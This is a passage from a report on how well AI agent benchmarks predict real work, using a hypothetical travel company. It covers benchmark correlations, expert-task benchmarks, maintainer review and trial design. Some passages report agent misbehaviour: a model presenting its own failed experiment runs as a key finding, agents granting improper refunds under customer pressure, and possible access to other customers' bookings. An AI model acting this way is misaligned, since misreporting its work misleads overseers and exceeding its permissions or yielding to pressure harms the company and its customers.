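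Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reached a similar result for agents. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a common scaffold and in its developer's own. A single factor explained most of the variation in scores. They then picked 12 benchmarks so that the ranking of systems on each of the other 42 had a correlation of 0.7 or more with the ranking on at least one of the 12. The difference between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as large as the difference between scaffolds. However, this compares the scaffolds' average effects, which don't change the order of the models, so it doesn't show whether a ranking holds across scaffolds.

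These correlations are high partly because the studies tested a wide range of models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6 in the case of Shi and colleagues. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks whose results span many years also tend to correlate more strongly.

Evidence that agents have specific strengths comes from narrower comparisons. Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues (2026), compared agents on six benchmarks without adapting them to each one. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes the study's design as five scaffold architectures combined with five models. According to Patel and colleagues, who proposed ranking systems by predictive validity, the rank correlations between Exgentic's benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.32 means that two randomly chosen systems rank in the same order on both benchmarks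 only about 61% of the time. Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agents are tuned to particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly. Even so, Rodionov reports that among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of architecture.

The agreement was weaker still on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Across the 36 pairs of benchmarks, Kendall's tau ranged from −0.40 to 0.59. The median was about 0.20, at which only about 60% of model pairs keep their order. Similar subject matter was a poor guide to which benchmarks agreed. The τ-bench Airline ranking was closer to the ranking on ScienceAgentBench (0.59) than to the one on Online-Mind2Web (0.32), and was almost unrelated to the one on SWE-bench Verified Mini (0.02). Some of these pairs have few models in common, so individual values are unreliable. But a travel company that chose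 a benchmark by topic alone could easily choose the wrong one.

Older tests of knowledge, mathematics and short coding problems may be even less useful for choosing an agent. *APTBench* (2025) found that scores on these tests correlated weakly, and mostly negatively, with scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench.

A rough calculation from Hardy and colleagues' estimates attributes about 69% of the true differences between models on a given benchmark to ability shared across benchmarks. Differences that hold across benchmarks have a variance of about 0.61, and strengths specific to one benchmark add about 0.27, so the share is 0.61/0.88. Because the 0.27 is uncertain, the share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. For complete systems, the same calculation gives about 56%, because scaffolds also suit some benchmarks better than others, but most scaffolds appear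 on too few benchmarks for a firm estimate.

If a shared ability accounted for 69% of the variance in models' true performance on one kind of work, a broad index that measured that ability perfectly would correlate with that performance at √0.69, or 0.83. A benchmark of exactly that work would do better only if its reliability were above 0.69. A close benchmark with a handful of tasks could therefore be a worse guide than a broad index because it is noisier.

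Shared ability explains less of the difference between models on a shortlist of strong ones. Suppose the travel company considers only leading models, and the variance in their shared ability is a quarter of that in the full field. If their specific strengths vary as much as before, shared ability accounts for about 36% of the differences between them. A broad index is therefore most useful for ruling out weak models, and a benchmark close to the deployment is most useful for choosing among strong ones, provided it has enough tasks.

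### Data that would separate the two explanations

Measuring how much specific strengths matter to a buyer would take results for the same systems on a broad set of benchmarks, on a benchmark close to some real work, and on the work itself, not just more correlations between public benchmarks. Researchers could first predict success at work from the combined score on the broad set alone, then check whether adding the close benchmark improves the prediction. The close benchmark will add little if a shared ability explains nearly all of the differences in success at work, and a good deal if specific strengths matter.

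The test would be much stronger with two or more workplaces. Suppose a travel company and a law firm tried the same ten systems. If performance depended on a shared ability, the systems would rank in roughly the same order at both. If it depended on strengths specific to each kind of work, the orders would differ, and the travel benchmark should predict the travel company's order better than the law firm's. If the benchmark predicted both equally well, its value would come from measuring the shared ability, even if its travel tasks looked realistic.

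The systems would have to be current and similar in quality, because including very weak models would bias the result towards finding a shared ability. Each model would also need to run in several scaffolds, or its good fit with one scaffold could be mistaken for a strength at one kind of work.

Most studies include too few systems to compare correlations reliably. Researchers would need about 55 systems in each of two separate groups to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.5. They could use fewer if every system took both tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how imprecise an estimate from a small sample can be. It applied generalizability theory to safety tests with five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

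## How benchmark scores compare with the outcomes of real work

A correlation between two benchmarks shows only that systems that score well on one tend to score well on the other. The travel company wants refunds that its customers and accountants accept, and it wants to save staff time even after counting the time spent checking them. A benchmark can measure success correctly, on suitable tasks and with the right system, but still measure an outcome that matters little to the company.

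Some benchmarks come closer to real outcomes by using tasks that professionals wrote or projects that clients once paid for. In software engineering, researchers have also asked the maintainers responsible for a project's code whether they would accept an agent's work. Other studies have timed developers with and without AI. Records from products in use would come even closer to real outcomes.

### Tasks from professionals

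To build the GDPval benchmark, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which much of the work is digital. Experts then devised 30 tasks for each occupation, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment manufacturer, following international standards that the agent has to look up. Other experts compare the agent's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare and finance work, notes that expert graders considered 89% of GDPval's 220 public tasks well specified.

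*APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent must find the relevant files among files from unrelated projects, and a language model checks its answer against a list of facts. The designers also used language models to make the tasks harder, so a low score partly reflects how they chose the tasks.

A third benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, based on projects that experts submitted and that had taken them days or weeks. Scripts do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with a hidden reference. In many tasks, work scores zero if it fails an essential condition. For example, a cutting path scores zero if the machine's tool would collide with anything.

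Requiring a checkable result changes which tasks a benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no script can check whether the game is good. They would accept a task that asks the agent to reproduce an existing game, although a client who commissions a game usually wants a new one.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed, and people compared the agent's work with the freelancer's. The table gives the best results from February 2026, except for the Agents' Last Exam result, which is from June.

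| | Origin of the tasks | Time for a person | Judge | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by experts | 7 hours on average | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Written by experts | 1–2 hours on average | Language model, against a list of facts | 30% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Days or weeks | Mostly scripts, against reference files | 24.0% |
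| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' past projects | 29 hours on average | People, against the freelancer's work | 4% |

Scores can differ widely even when benchmarks use nearly the same criterion. In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a human's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met that standard on 71% of GDPval's tasks and 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The benchmarks differ mainly in the type of work. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects typically end in a 3D model, a video or a piece of music.

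Agents' Last Exam reports another large drop for a single system. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold completes 82% of Terminal-Bench tasks, but only 23.3% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that run on Linux and suit command-line agents. Both benchmarks rely on automatic checks, so this drop is also due more to differences in the tasks than to differences in the outcome scored.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET category, because many kinds of work do not justify the price of the strongest models. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. None of these selections resembles the travel company's mix of refunds, supplier changes and reconciliations.

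### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that involved physical work, results that take months to appear, or products that a reviewer could not inspect in a web browser. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. After further filtering and some additions from outside Upwork, the final set had 240 projects in 23 categories. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, made to fit a recorded voiceover.

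The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators can therefore reject an amateurish-looking floor plan that a script might pass because it meets every written requirement.

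The original client never sees the agent's work, and the agent cannot ask questions or revise its work after feedback. The index also leaves out jobs that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. Some clients would send a nearly finished job back once and then accept it, so the automation rate may understate how often an agent could satisfy them.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly all the early work was bad. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree 94.2% of the time. The researchers reduced the risk of undeserved passes by rechecking everything evaluators had marked as successful.

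When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The other five agents completed between two and five each. These differences are too small to show which agent is better, so the first results could not have confirmed or refuted any other benchmark's ranking. The six projects Manus completed were also cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

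The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% (99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who still relied on the original 2.5% would badly underestimate current agents.

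Better models account for only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the summer tests, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the other models' budget, because it costs more to run.

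The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music. Task length was a useful guide to difficulty in OSWorld 2.0's desktop workflows, but it isn't for every mix of tasks.

### Three models, two orders

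Three models ran on both Agents' Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, using their developers' scaffolds plus a tool for operating the screen.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | 8.3% |

GPT-5.5 came first on Agents' Last Exam and last on the Remote Labor Index. It led Fable 5 by only about three tasks on Agents' Last Exam, so the two were effectively tied. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 38 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped it, as may the amount of visual work in the projects.

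Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on freelance projects would also have been hard to predict from OSWorld-Verified, a popular desktop benchmark. The two models scored only 2.5 points apart on the benchmark, but Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. However, three models are far too few to estimate a correlation.

### Judging the same work twice

These comparisons change both the tasks and the criterion. To find out whether a benchmark scores the wrong outcome, researchers need to have the same work judged twice, once by the benchmark's rule and once by the people who would have to accept it.

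The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an automatic judge that opened the agent's and the freelancer's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%.

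The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help someone choose a model but not forecast how much of its work a client would accept. An automatic grader whose scores matched people's for last year's agents can score this year's far too high, because newer agents produce work that looks better than it is. In one project, where a client asked for a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model that did not match it. The judge would have had to open the 3D model in 3D software to detect the mismatch.

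### Code that passes its tests

Programming suits this comparison because benchmarks usually grade code with automatic tests, while real projects have maintainers who review it. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge into the projects. It often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was poorly written.

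In a larger METR study in 2026, maintainers reviewed code changes that agents from 2024 and 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. According to the summary in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the maintainers would not merge about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. At that rate, an agent that passed the tests on 60% of the tasks would produce acceptable code for about 30% of them.

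Maintainers' review can change how agents rank if some write cleaner code than others. Suppose one agent passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those solutions, while another passes on 60% and they accept two-thirds. Maintainers would then accept the second agent's work on 40% of tasks and the first's on 35%. But they also reject some human-written code, sometimes as a matter of taste, so a fair comparison needs their acceptance rate for human work.

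FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%. That score is for the benchmark's tasks, whereas METR's "half" refers only to changes that had already passed their tests, so the two figures don't show that agents have made no progress.

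Merged code may still cause a fault months later, or add a feature that nobody uses. A company that pays for software cares about both, but the maintainer knows neither when deciding whether to merge.

### Timing developers

Even acceptable code may not save time if a developer has to explain the task, wait for the agent and correct the result. METR measured how AI affected developers' speed in a controlled trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

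That trial tested tools that are now nearly two years old. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, and new participants about 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR also warned in February 2026 that the comparison had become unreliable, because developers were declining to take part, or withholding tasks, to avoid working without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true time saving was probably larger.

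A trial like this captures drawbacks that no benchmark score includes, such as the time spent reading wrong answers. It does not compare several agents, so it can't show whether the one with the best benchmark score saves the most time. But it gives the travel company a reason not to rely on its employees' impressions of how much time an agent saves.

### From code to bookings and refunds

The studies of merging and of working time all cover programming, so their figures don't apply directly to other work. Code has many qualities that tests don't check but that matter because other people will have to read it and build on it for years. Fewer such qualities matter in a hotel booking. If the agent has moved the right guest to the right nights at the right price, little else about the change matters. The gap between the share of work that passes the tests and the share that people would accept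 is therefore probably smaller for the travel company's supplier changes than for code.

Reconciliations have more in common with programming. An accountant has to follow the agent's spreadsheet, find out why the agent matched one invoice to another, and perhaps reuse the file next month. A grader that checks only the totals could pass work that the accountant would rather redo. The developer trials are also relevant, because a person would be working alongside the agent.

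A maintainer can reject a bad code change before it does any harm, but an agent that handles refunds alone may send the money before anyone checks. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmark runs in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Scores can also understate how well service agents perform. Kirgis and colleagues read the records of agents' attempts at τ-bench's airline tasks and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the rate at which agents succeeded in all five attempts at a task by nearly 50%.

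### An organisation's own standard

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work and judged them as it would judge its employees. Six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Unlike the code studies, this test covered several kinds of office work, and the people judging the results had a direct interest in using them.

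In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye say they would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An editor might need to understand the whole experiment to catch that mistake.

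The test also leaves out work that agents can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If an organisation keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, scores on its test can stay low while agents take over more of its work.

Epoch AI's index of general capability partly predicted these results. GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first on Epoch AI's own tasks, also shared first place on the index at the time, with Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 did equally well on the tasks but ranked behind both models on the index, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including those two. None of the six, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees,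 which required work to be acceptable without revision.

### Records from products in use

The most useful evidence for the travel company would show how well benchmark scores predict the results of agents already doing its kind of work. It would compare several agents' scores with how many cases each agent resolved, how many it passed to staff and how many someone had to redo.

Research from inside a company does not always compare benchmark scores with the outcomes of real work. For example, *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month. The researchers used 574 runs of an internal benchmark to find out how many of its 519 questions they could skip, since each run took about three hours. With 300 questions, their best method ranked versions of the agent almost exactly as the full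 benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.992.

She and Lin tested versions of a production agent, but the correlation they found is between scores on part of a test and scores on the whole of the same test. Analysts at the company wrote the questions, an automatic grader marked the answers, and none of the data came from users. The result supports using part of the test as a cheaper substitute for the whole, but it doesn't show that the benchmark predicts performance in production or that users are happier with versions that score higher.

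OpenAI's customer with the 30,000 web portals reported a production outcome for only one model, GPT-5.4, which is too few to calculate a correlation with benchmark scores.

Production records need as much scrutiny as benchmark scores. A company might count a case as resolved when the customer stops writing, even if the customer has given up. An agent's escalation rate, the share of cases it passes to staff, can be low because it solves problems well or because it refuses to hand cases over. Rework is harder to hide, but staff may not discover a wrong refund until they prepare the monthly accounts.

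Articles about AI agents sometimes cite a single figure for the difference between benchmarks and production, such as a "37% gap". A buyer should reject such a figure unless its source names the systems, the benchmark and the outcome. It may also be unclear whether the gap is in percentage points or a proportion of the score. An agent that scores 80% on the benchmark would succeed 43% of the time in the first case and about 50% in the second. Measured gaps also vary too much for one number to represent them. The gap was about 5 points in one study when people replaced simulated customers, while maintainers turned down half of the code that had passed tests.

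### What the workplace contributes

A weak correlation between benchmark scores and results at work would not necessarily mean that the benchmark was bad. Results also depend on how a company organises the work, how well its staff know the agent's weaknesses and who checks what. Suppose the true success rates of different agents have a standard deviation of 5 points, and differences between companies add an independent standard deviation of 12 points. Even a benchmark that measured the agents perfectly would have a correlation of only

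5 / √(5² + 12²) = 0.38

with results across companies that each use a different agent. If one company tried all the agents on similar requests with the same staff, the correlation could be close to 1.

The time it takes to check an agent's work can alone determine whether the agent is worth using. Suppose a clerk at the travel company takes 5 minutes to process a refund, so 100 refunds take 500 minutes. An agent gets 80 of them right, and the clerk checks all 100 and redoes the 20 failures at 5 minutes each. If each check takes 1 minute, the total is 200 minutes, a saving of 60%. If each check takes 4 minutes, the total is 500 minutes and the agent saves nothing. Raising the agent's success rate to 90% would then save only 10%, much less than the 60% saved by cutting each check to 1 minute.

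Brand and Burnham expect that when agents score highly on benchmarks of professional work, people will spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. A company that gives its staff a very capable agent but doesn't change their procedures may see little benefit.

If agents work in the same company, on similar cases and with the same staff, differences between workplaces can't explain a weak correlation between their benchmark scores and their results. Across enough agents and cases, a weak correlation is then evidence against using the benchmark to predict performance at that company. The workplace can also change which agent is best. An agent that hands difficult refunds to a clerk may suit a company with clerks on duty all day, while one that attempts every refund may do better overnight, provided its mistakes are easy to reverse.

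## Selecting benchmarks and running a local trial before buying

So little evidence links benchmark scores to refunds that customers and accountants accept that the travel company has to collect some of its own. It can't test every agent on the market, but it can use benchmarks to narrow the field and then run a local trial, a test of the remaining systems on a sample of its own tasks. A sensible order of work is:

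1. Describe the workload from records, because the share of each type of task can decide which agent does best.
2. Write down the outcome that matters and the lowest acceptable success rate before looking at any scores. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever measure flatters the favourite.
3. Discard benchmarks that fail a premise the decision needs.
4. Use the remaining benchmarks to choose three or four systems.
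5. Test those systems on local tasks, with the scaffold and permissions they would have in use.
6. Read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did, because a pass or fail doesn't explain itself.
7. Keep measuring after launch, because the agent, the websites and the customers will change.

### From records to a shortlist

The company could start with a random sample of 300 requests from the past year, since a single month might miss the season when storms cancel flights. The sample should include requests that staff refused and ones that customers abandoned, which a log of completed bookings leaves out. If the sample included only refunds that staff had approved, the company couldn't tell whether an agent would also grant forbidden ones.

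For refunds, the company might count a case as a success if the right amount reaches the right account, the fare rules allow it, and nobody has to reopen the case within 30 days. The lowest acceptable success rate depends on what happens to failures. If a clerk takes 2 minutes to check each refund and 5 to redo a failed one, each refund takes the clerk 2 + 5 × (1 − p) minutes on average, where p is the agent's success rate. Without the agent, each refund takes 5 minutes, so the agent saves time only if p is above 40%. To cover the agent's price, the company might require 60%, which would save a minute per refund.

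Which benchmarks to discard depends on whether the company wants a ranking or a forecast. To rank agents for a shortlist, it can keep a benchmark whose grader is equally lenient to every system. τ-bench's original airline tasks would be unsuitable because they favour agents that fail to act. To forecast how many clerks to keep, the company needs a benchmark close to its own work, or a good idea of how much the benchmark's scores differ from performance on that work.

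*Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives recommendations for designing language-model benchmarks, and several of them make good questions for a vendor. Are the tasks representative? Could the test material have ended up in a model's training data? Did anyone compare the systems statistically and analyse the errors? The company should also ask which version of the benchmark the vendor ran, which scaffold and grader it used, and how many attempts it allowed.

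| If the agent will | Look for a benchmark with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change records under a written policy | Database grading and some requests the agent must refuse | Corrected τ-bench airline tasks |
| Find its rules in many documents | A policy the agent has to search for | τ³-bench banking tasks |
| Answer the phone | Speech with accents, noise and interruptions | τ-Voice |
| Use a few portals with its own accounts | Copied sites that have similar forms | WebArena-Verified |
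| Visit many public websites | Recent live runs that end in a submission | ClawBench |
| Work for an hour or more across files | Long workflows scored on full completion | OSWorld 2.0 |
| Produce work that someone has to accept | People judging the finished product | Remote Labor Index |

The travel company needs the first, fourth, fifth and sixth rows. No single benchmark covers all four, so the company would shortlist systems that do well on several benchmarks. It would also keep any system that missed the cut-off by a margin that could be due to chance.

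Buyers can also use price and speed to shorten the list. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on identical virtual machines. On 50 OSWorld tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the best score, 91.6%, at $0.11 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about as long and cost $0.71. Kimi K3 got the same score as GPT-6 Astra at one of Astra's settings but took 4.4 times as long per task. That delay hardly matters for overnight reconciliations, but it could make an agent useless to a customer waiting in a chat window.

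### How many tasks a trial needs

If an agent succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks, a trial of 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and a trial of 200 tasks has a margin of about 6. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

A trial needs more tasks when the agent's success rate is close to the rate the company requires. If the company requires 60%, a score of 70% on 50 tasks isn't quite enough, because the true rate could be as low as 57%. With the same score on 200 tasks, the lower end is about 64%, which is above the requirement. If an agent gets only 6 of its first 20 tasks right, the company can already drop it, because an agent with a true rate of 70% would do that badly less than once in a thousand trials.

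All the candidates should get the same tasks. Otherwise one system may score higher just because it drew easier ones. Suppose system A succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and system B on 60 of a different 100. The margin on the 10-point difference is about 13 points, so A's lead could be luck. Now suppose both attempt the same 100 tasks, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 55 | 15 |
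| A fails | 5 | 25 |

The scores are still 70 and 60, but the margin of error on the difference is now about 8.5 points, so A is probably better. The two systems had the same result on 80 tasks, which don't help show which is better, and A won 15 of the other 20. The company would need about 237 tasks for each system to get the same precision with separate sets of tasks.

Repeating a task gives different information from adding a new one. *New Report*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, announces a February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI tests. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on one fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). A buyer nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, because next month's refunds won't be the ones in the trial. Generalized accuracy also has a wider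 margin of error, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly in general.

With 200 runs available, the company could run 200 tasks once each or 50 tasks four times each. If half of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and half from chance differences between runs of the same task, the margin of error on the success rate is about 6 percentage points for the first plan and about 10 for the second. Running more tasks therefore gives a better estimate. But the company also needs to know whether the agent's failures are predictable, so it could run most tasks once and perhaps 20 of them several times.

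### Choosing the tasks

When running only part of a benchmark, it is hard to do better than picking the tasks at random. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of picking tasks without first running any agent on the benchmark. It used published results from ten agent benchmarks, each with 12 to 101 agents, and measured how close the success rate on a fifth of the tasks came to the rate on all of them. With random selection, the typical error was 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified (100 of 500 tasks), 4.8 on Online-Mind2Web (48 of 240) and 10.8 on τ-bench's airline tasks (10 of 50).

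The best method overall was to sort the tasks into categories by features such as subject and length and take one from each category in turn. It reduced the error to 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.7 on Online-Mind2Web. It did slightly worse than random selection on the airline tasks and much worse on a set of programming contests, where its error was 13.8 points compared with 4.2 for random selection. One possible reason is that it takes as many tasks from a small category as from a large one. The travel company can avoid this by choosing tasks of each type at random, in proportion to that type's share of the workload. A trial of 200 tasks would then have 120 bookings and refunds, 50 supplier changes and 30 reconciliations.

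Filling a trial with difficult cases is a good way to find out how an agent fails, but it gives a poor estimate of the success rate. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate each task's difficulty and then ran the hardest fifth. On Online-Mind2Web, a typical agent failed 44 of the 48 tasks chosen this way, compared with about 30 of 48 chosen at random, and the estimated success rate was off by 26.5 points. Choosing tasks of middling difficulty, which Ndzomga had used to rank agents cheaply, also gave poor estimates. The company should therefore keep a separate set of hard cases, such as refunds on group bookings, and leave their results out of the success rate.

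She and Lin, who studied an agent that answers data questions at Meta, measured how accurately a small sample of questions estimates a benchmark score when a company has records of earlier runs. With 50 of the benchmark's 519 questions chosen at random, the estimate was off by 4.4 points on average. That corresponds to a 95% margin of about 11 points, much as the formula would predict. They then sorted the questions by how often earlier versions of the agent had failed them, split them into 50 equal groups and took the middle question from each, which reduced the average error to 3.3 points. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.8 points for random selection and 1.4 points for the sorted method.

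More elaborate methods can be less accurate than random selection when the sample is small. Adaptive testing, which Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, uses a system's answers so far to choose the next question that should reveal the most about its ability. When She and Lin tried a simple version with 50 questions, the average error was 6.5 points, worse than random selection, though it did better than random selection from about 100 questions upward. Adaptive testing also needs estimates of each question's difficulty, which a first-time buyer doesn't have. All these studies measure error against results on the full benchmark, not against performance on real work.

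Fewer tasks can be cut from a benchmark when the tasks are long. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the smallest set of tasks that ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full benchmark was 50 of 295 for OSWorld, but 52 of 63 for OSWorld 2.0. This is partly because 63 is already a small number, but long workflows probably also have less in common with one another. Thirty reconciliations may therefore be the minimum for the travel company. If an agent succeeded on 30% of them, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

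### Running the trial

The company should test the product it would receive, with the same scaffold, model version and spending limits, since changing the scaffold alone can make a large difference. Xiao ran four models in three scaffolds on 68 fixed office tasks, and for one model the number of tasks completed in all three attempts varied by 13 between scaffolds. The trial should also use the permissions the agent would have in deployment. In a vendor's demonstration the agent may be able to see every customer record, while the company's security team might let it see only the booking in question.

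Old cases make convenient trial tasks because staff have already dealt with them. The agent can work in a copy of the booking system, and a clerk can compare its result with what the company did at the time. When the two differ, the clerk shouldn't assume the agent is wrong, because employees make mistakes too and some requests have more than one acceptable answer. The clerk shouldn't know which system produced the result. A second clerk should independently grade a sample of the cases. If the two clerks often disagree, the refund rules are probably too vague for any agent to follow.

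When the trial uses old cases, the agent may ask for something the customer never gave, such as a booking reference, so somebody has to play the customer. Employees who don't handle refunds are a reasonable choice, provided they use their own words and know only what the customer knew.

Preparing such tasks takes knowledge of the work. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) lists the main jobs as defining tasks that reflect expertise in the field, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the conclusions. The clerks are better placed than the IT department to define the tasks, and they will notice when a trial case lacks something that every real case includes.

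### What the transcripts add

Kirgis and colleagues read the records of 13 agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, since both patterns suggest a fault in the test. Language models then read each record alongside the answer key, without seeing the grade, and judged whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked the suspect tasks by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

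A company's own trial will have faults like these, since it will have been tested much less than τ-bench. If all the candidates fail the same refund task, someone should check the task for errors before attributing the failures to the agents.

Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer was told to push for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about equal five-attempt success, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but a travel company's customers will push for exceptions, so its trial should include some persistent customers and count improper refunds separately.

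Some failures are easy to fix. Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks on some benchmarks, and in which adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. Suppose an agent fails 15 of 50 refunds, and the transcripts show that in nine of them it lacked permission to open the payment record. The company can grant the permission and rerun those nine, along with some refunds that had succeeded, to check that the change hasn't broken anything. A rival agent that failed 12 refunds because it misread fare rules would score higher but be harder to fix.

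They advise first deciding what reading the records is meant to find out, and making sure the records contain everything the agent saw. The reader then needs a written rule for labelling what happened. If a language model applies the rule, people should check its labels on records that weren't used to write the rule. Finally, the reader should compare the labels with the results. If agents that skip the confirmation step succeed just as often as those that don't, skipping it doesn't explain the failures, though it may still break the company's rules.

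For a trial with three systems and 50 tasks, one person can read all the failures and perhaps ten successes from each system in a few days. The successes are worth reading because an agent may get the right result in a way the company wouldn't allow, such as opening another customer's booking to copy a fare code.

### Combining a benchmark with a trial

The benchmark result still has some value after the trial. Its value depends on its transfer error, which is the typical gap between the success rate a benchmark predicts for a system and the system's true success rate on the company's own work.

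Suppose that, after reweighting for the company's mix of tasks, a benchmark predicts 75% success for one system, and the transfer error has a standard deviation of 15 points. In the trial, the system succeeds on 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%. The standard error of that figure is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 6.9 points. The usual way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance:

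combined = (75/15² + 60/6.9²) / (1/15² + 1/6.9²) ≈ 63%

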